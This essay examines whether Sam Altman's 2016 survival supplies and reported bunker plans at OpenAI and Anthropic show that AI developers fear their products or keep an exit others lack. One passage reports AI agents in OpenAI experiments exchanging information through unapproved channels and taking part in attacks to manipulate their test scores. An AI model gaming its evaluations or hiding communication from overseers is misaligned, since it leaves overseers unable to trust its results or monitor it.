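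But a purchase is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 rich investors privately expect an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that the supplies are worth buying for pandemics alone and do nothing against AI, so 30 percent of investors buy them whatever they think about AI. Then 60 of the 200 worried investors own supplies, and so do 240 of the other 800. Of the 300 owners, 60 expect an AI catastrophe, which is 20 percent, the same share as among all 1,000 investors. In that case, knowing that someone owns gas masks doesn't help us guess what they think about AI.

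In practice, people who worry about AI may worry more about everything. If 45 percent of the worried investors buy supplies instead of 30 percent, 90 of them own supplies, along with the same 240 others. The share of owners who expect an AI catastrophe then rises from 20 percent to 27 percent, which is still weak support for an accusation. The supplies would be strong evidence only if hardly anyone bought them for other reasons. Many people do buy them for other reasons, and Altman himself had talked mostly about a virus.

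Someone who feared a lesser AI disaster, such as a cyberattack on the power grid, would have an extra reason to buy water and batteries. But buying them for that reason would show a fear of a few weeks of disruption rather than armageddon.

The dates are a problem too. Harrison Dupré writes that the AI race has set off a new wave of fear among the tech elite, and offers Altman's supplies as an example. He listed them six years before ChatGPT's release. She gives the year, but doesn't explain how a list from 2016 can be evidence of a new fear.

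Altman had already published his fear of AI on his blog in 2015, so the 2016 remarks did not reveal a private fear. How he runs OpenAI is better evidence of whether he meant it, because delaying a product could cost him far more than buying emergency supplies.

### Does prepping contradict his optimism?

In *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, Jeannette Cooperman (2025) uses the list to question Altman's optimism. She reports that he recommends *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the British physicist David Deutsch, to people he likes. Deutsch argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow once they know how. Altman's own forecasts are similarly hopeful. He has written of a "glorious future" and expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Cooperman asks why, if he really believes this, he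 is stockpiling guns, gold and gas masks.

She assumes that a person who expected unbounded progress would have no reason to prepare for a collapse, and infers that Altman, who does prepare, can't really expect such progress. Cooperman's "worst-case" explanation is that Altman privately recognises the risk of societal collapse and is in AI for the power and the money.

Prepping is consistent with optimism, because expecting things to go well is different from being certain that they will. Supplies are insurance against an unlikely disaster, which is roughly how Altman explained his friends' prepping in 2016. His forecasts also cover decades, while bottled water and antibiotics are for weeks or months. Most people became much richer and healthier over the twentieth century, which also included the 1918 influenza pandemic and two world wars. Someone who correctly predicted this trend in 1900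 would still have benefited from stored food several times.

Deutsch's claim also does not rule out disasters. He says that people can solve their problems if they have the right knowledge, but a new virus can spread before anyone has it.

Cooperman's own quotations show that Altman's public optimism has limits. In 2021 he said most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted to AI. In 2023 he said, "Stuff is going to be lost here," which she takes to mean jobs. She also described a nine-year-old list in the present tense, but Altman had talked about his reinforced basements that summer, so he had probably not given up prepping.

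The insurance reply works for pandemics and wars, but less well for AI. In 2015 Altman did not treat the danger from AI as small. If he still sees it that way, AI is not a tail risk, and comparing his supplies to fire insurance doesn't reconcile that view with his forecasts of abundance. He may have become much more confident since then, but his supplies aren't evidence either way.

The comparison with insurance has another weakness. People who insure their houses do not usually increase the risk of fire, whereas Altman is building one of the technologies that he has called dangerous. It may be consistent for him to prepare for disasters, but that doesn't make it right for him to add to the danger. Most of Cooperman's essay is about this larger complaint, which doesn't depend on his disaster prepping. She describes suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and she accuses Altman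 of dismissing the casualties as a necessary part of progress while asking for less regulation.

The list doesn't support her explanation about power and money either, because a developer with entirely selfless motives would still need clean water in an emergency.

### Do developers keep an exit that others lack?

Nie Feng makes the broadest argument, in an essay that the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 republished on 9 October 2026. It opens with Altman's guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks. Ten years later, Nie continues, the same man is explaining to the public why it should accept some of the risks of AI. The argument has these steps:

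1. A few people decide how fast to develop a technology that could harm everyone.
2. They can afford refuges, and most people can't.
3. A refuge would spare them some of the harm, or at least they think it would.
4. They ask everyone else to accept the risk.
5. So they are imposing on others a danger that they do not expect to share fully, and they have no right to do that.

Harrison Dupré makes a similar point at the end of her article, writing that the billionaires behind the AI race have everything they might need to survive the consequences of their own actions.

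The difference in means is real, as Nie's grandest example shows. The estate of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai has cost an estimated $270 million or more, and the plans include an underground shelter of about 465 square metres with an escape hatch. Altman fits the argument less well, because Nie accuses developers of preparing their exits in secret, but the evidence against Altman is something he said in front of a reporter. Nie also allows that Silicon Valley's earlier refuges may have been for pandemics or unrest, and that only the newer ones are aimed at AI.

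### What Altman asked people to tolerate

Nie takes Altman's view on accepting risk from a Reuters report of 4 October 2026. ITmedia's *「AIの多少の悪影響は許容すべき」 OpenAIアルトマン氏、“AIが暴走”してなおAnthropicと主張がズレる訳* (2026), a Japanese article that also carries Reuters' name, traces the words to Politico's podcast *Decoded*. Altman was therefore speaking to Politico, not Reuters.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quotes the exchange more fully. The interviewer asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from that of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to decide how to use it. He would not give those up for a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse, because he thought people would do far more good than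 harm with AI. He added that shutting people out of the technology was another way for things to go "horribly wrong".

Nie leaves out that Altman also set a limit. Altman said society should accept "bounded risks", which he described as risks that we understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". Kanchwala (2026), in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, reports that the risks Altman rejects include a serious loss of control over AI systems.

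Nie's contrast between the two remarks is much weaker once the limit is restored. Altman was asking people to put up with hacks and scams, and land in Big Sur doesn't protect anyone from those. His supplies are for the kind of disaster he said no one should accept. A billionaire does suffer less from a scam than a pensioner does, but that is because he has more money, not because he has stored supplies.

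Nie's better objection to the word "bounded" would be that someone has to judge which risks are bounded, and OpenAI misjudged one before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), citing the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's experiments exchanged information through unapproved channels, and about 700 took part in the attacks. They were trying to manipulate their test scores. Nie reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that researchers still cannot fully understand or monitor their models. Altman's rule of accepting only risks "that we understand" is hard to apply if Pachocki is right.

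### Refuges planned with AI in mind

Altman is a poor test case for the exit argument because he never said the supplies were for AI in particular, and in 2023 he said that nothing he owned would help if AGI went wrong. Ilya Sutskever and some early Anthropic employees are better test cases, since they reportedly talked about refuges because of AI.

Sutskever's 2023 promise of a bunker before AGI comes from *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that Sutskever said the scientists who made AGI would need protection because governments around the world would badly want such a powerful technology. He added that entering the bunker would be "optional".

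The bunker was therefore meant to protect the scientists from people who wanted the AI, rather than from the AI itself. It would have given some protection against a missile, but not for long against a government that controlled the ground above it. Sutskever may have had more in mind than he said. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that building AGI would bring about "Literally a rapture." Nie treats the bunker as a sign that Sutskever feared his own creation, but also notes that it was only a proposal.

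The Anthropic story comes from The Wall Street Journal, and the outlets that repeated it disagree about what happened. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) says that in the company's early days, employees seriously discussed buying land in remote parts of the United States in case AI caused civilisation to collapse, but did not buy any. Nie writes that some early employees are considering a purchase now, so that they can leave quickly if AI goes wrong. The Korea Daily, which also drew on the Journal, reports that some employees are already scouting properties, under a headline saying that tech workers "buy bunkers".

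All three accounts are second-hand. The safest reading is that some people at Anthropic have at least talked about remote land as a refuge from an AI disaster. This is closer to Nie's allegation than anything Altman said in 2016, but it doesn't show that anyone has finished building a refuge. Vesti.az doesn't say how many people took part.

### Would an exit work, and does believing in one matter?

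Critics tend to confuse the claim that a refuge would save its owner with the claim that having one makes a developer less careful. A useless refuge could still do harm if its owner trusted it. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, in which people insured against a loss do less to prevent it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks releasing a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse that would kill anyone without a refuge. He believes his own refuge would save him nine times out of ten, so he puts his risk of dying at 1 percent and everyone else's at 10 percent. If the refuge turns out to be worthless, his risk is also 10 percent, but he has already decided whether to release the system based on the lower figure.

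Whether escape would work depends on the disaster. Remote land could help its owner survive a long blackout, but not the kind of machine Altman described in 2015. If such a machine arrived, the developers would die along with everyone else, so the complaint that they will escape the consequences is mistaken. An older plan also depended on a disaster that left survivors. Court filings from 2023 showed that foundations linked to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had invested $500 million in Anthropic, had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there. According to The Korea Daily, the bunkers were for a catastrophe that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of people.

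There is little evidence that refuges make developers careless. None of these writers names a developer who took a risk because he had somewhere to hide. If anything, Sutskever's case suggests the opposite. A few months after he talked about the bunker, he helped oust Altman, and he later left OpenAI along with colleagues who thought the company no longer cared enough about safety. The worry that leads a person to plan a shelter may also make him more careful at work, though one case isn't enough to tell which effect is more common.

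Competition, which Nie's essay also discusses, better explains weak caution. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. By Nie's account, the company rewrote the policy in early 2026 so that it would need to delay only if it was well ahead and its rivals were unlikely to catch up soon. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would protect nobody if competitors carried on. A developer without a refuge faces the same pressure. Altman also gave competition as his reason for hurrying when he spoke to Theo Von in 2025.

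Altman's conduct in 2026 is mixed, and it can be explained without reference to a refuge. In August OpenAI backed a California law that makes AI companies publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and report any loss of control over a model. OpenAI also asked for the law to cover monitoring during development. In September Altman and Amodei urged the UN Security Council to set up an American-led coalition on AI safety standards, which the US government rejected. But Altman wants lighter rules than Amodei, who has proposed a regulator with the power to block the release of unsafe models. OpenAI's commercial interests could explain that difference, as could the belief in people's freedom to use AI that Altman described to Politico.

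Nie's final complaint still holds, because it is about who gets to decide. Nie writes that developers may choose where to put their bunkers but have no authority to choose how much risk everyone else should bear. That would also be true of a developer who had no bunker and expected to die with everyone else. Altman understood the objection in 2016. Cooperman quotes him as saying that if he were not involved in AI himself, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" She adds that he seldom makes such concessions now.
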